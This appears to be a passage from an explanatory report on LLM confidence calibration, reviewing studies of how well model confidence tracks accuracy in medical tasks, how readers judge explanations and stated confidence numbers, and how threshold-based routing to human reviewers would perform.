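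The psychiatry study used models from 2024 or earlier, and the radiology study used two models from 2024 and Grok 4, from July 2025. Tests of newer models give mixed results. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports correlations between confidence and accuracy of −0.09 for ChatGPT-5 and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5, neither distinguishable from zero. But *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making*, which used real patients' data on a hip condition, reports a strong positive relationship for GPT-5 and a weak one for Grok 4. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported medium confidence even when it was right, and DeepSeek-R1 gave some wrong decisions high confidence. Sánchez tested models from 2026, but on charts and financial documents instead of medical questions.

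### What readers make of an explanation

Most people who use a chatbot never see a confidence number, so they read a fluent explanation and decide how far to trust it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well people make this judgment.

In the main experiments, 301 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, an older Google model. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations.

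The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, taken from token probabilities for the multiple-choice questions and from P(True) for trivia. The models did not report a confidence number, and participants never saw one. The comparison therefore shows how much usable information fails to reach the reader, but it does not test self-reported confidence.

In the second experiment, the other 179 participants read explanations in nine styles. The models wrote them to sound "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", each in a long version, a short version and a version without reasons. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People trusted the unsure explanations less. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the answer alone, so a developer could raise readers' trust considerably just by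 letting the model write more. The extra length did not help readers recognize correct answers, as their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without reasons.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched, such as a "not sure" explanation of an answer with a low token probability.

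| Model | Measure | Model's confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Matched wording closed much of the gap in all three cases. This improvement is somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs between the three wordings to give the best results on the same ratings. When averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the scores for readers of GPT-3.5's explanations were an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, still better than with default explanations.

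The choice of questions also exaggerates the readers' overconfidence. To get a full range of confidence levels, the researchers included many questions on which the model was unsure. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger set of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected 85% accuracy, which was correct for the larger set, would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The low AUROC is harder to explain by the choice of questions.

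Matched wording improved readers' judgment of the model's answers but not the accuracy of their own, which they gave on the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's. Recognizing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

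### Showing readers a number

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing people a model's stated confidence beside its answer. Participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and stated how confident they were. One group then saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 8B, another saw the answer with the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could then revise their responses.

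Seeing a model's answer raised participants' accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, with no significant difference between those who saw only the answer and those who also saw the number. But confidence rose more than accuracy in both groups. Overconfidence started at about 4 points and grew by 4.2 points with the answer alone and by 7.6 with the answer and the number.

GPT-4o overstated its confidence, averaging 94% when it was right 63% of the time. Its stated confidence was still related to its accuracy. In a straight-line fit, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time when it stated 100%, and accuracy fell by about 26 points for each 10-point drop in stated confidence. By that fit, its answers at 85% were right only about 41% of the time, less often than random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Readers could not be expected to know that "85% confident" meant the answer was probably wrong.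 Model answers with a stated confidence between 80% and 90% did not make participants more accurate, but raised their overconfidence by 16 points when they saw the number and 13 when they didn't. Sun and colleagues showed the numbers unconverted. Using graded answers to convert them to expected accuracy might have given participants a useful warning.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 participants without medical jobs each answered eight medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could also follow links and search the web. One group saw the model's self-reported score as a bar, two groups saw uncertainty marked for individual reasoning steps or words, and a control group saw no uncertainty information.

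Accuracy was 61.7% with the bar and 65.7% without it, a difference that wasn't significant. Participants who saw the bar were slightly less confident in their own answers (4.09 against 4.25 on a five-point scale), but they agreed with the model about as often as the control group. Marking individual words made people agree with the model more. With 48 people per group and eight questions each, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select answers for good confidence scores, because they wanted to reflect what models currently produce.

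Verbal warnings have a better record. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty worked less well. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the same work, along with a 2025 experiment, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust and accuracy. Reliability matters because readers respond to signs of certainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, so a sign that doesn't track correctness will shift their confidence in the wrong direction about as readily as in the right one.

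### Sending doubtful answers to a person

Software can also use confidence without showing it to a reader, by releasing answers at or above a threshold and sending the rest to a person. Boie and colleagues suggest this for medicine, provided that the confidence is well calibrated, and warn of a trade-off. Raising the threshold lets through fewer mistakes but holds back more correct answers. Their paper mistakenly says that a lower threshold lets through fewer confidently wrong answers.

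Grok's ratings in the radiology study are detailed enough to work out an example. Gemini marked 202 of Grok's 4,000 answers as inadequate. Grok rated 2,768 answers at 10, and 114 of those were inadequate. If a clinic released only the answers rated 10, a person would have to check the other

$$4{,}000 - 2{,}768 = 1{,}232$$

answers. These contain 202 − 114 = 88 of the inadequate ones.

| Rule | Answers checked | Inadequate answers caught | Inadequate answers released |
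|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything rated below 10 | 1,232 | 88 | 114 |
| Check the same number at random | 1,232 | about 62 | about 140 |

The clinic would check 31% of the answers and catch 44% of the inadequate ones, only about 26 more than if it checked the same number at random. More than half of the inadequate answers would still reach patients. The AUROC of this split is about 0.57. A lower threshold would be almost useless, because about 200 of the 202 inadequate answers were rated at least 8, including all seven that Gemini marked as seriously wrong. The threshold can't be raised, because 10 is the top of the scale.

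Because Gemini marked strictly, the number of truly inadequate answers was probably much smaller than these counts, and those answers could be spread differently across the ratings. A clinic would need its own specialists to mark answers before choosing a threshold.

The repeated answers in the psychiatry study would have made a better filter. GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times on 90% of the questions it got right and 25% of those it got wrong. If a psychiatrist had checked every question on which the ten answers differed, they would have reviewed about 31 of the 150 questions and caught 18 of the 24 mistakes. The comparison is rough because answers to exam questions are easier to match and grade than explanations for patients. The method also takes ten calls per question.

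The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every mistake. In the radiology study, individual radiologists at first missed an average of 12.4% of the deficiencies. At that rate, the reviewer would catch about 77 of the 88. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, who mostly lacked specialist knowledge, would have caught far fewer. They usually accepted the model's answer, and when they didn't, they were right only a third of the time.
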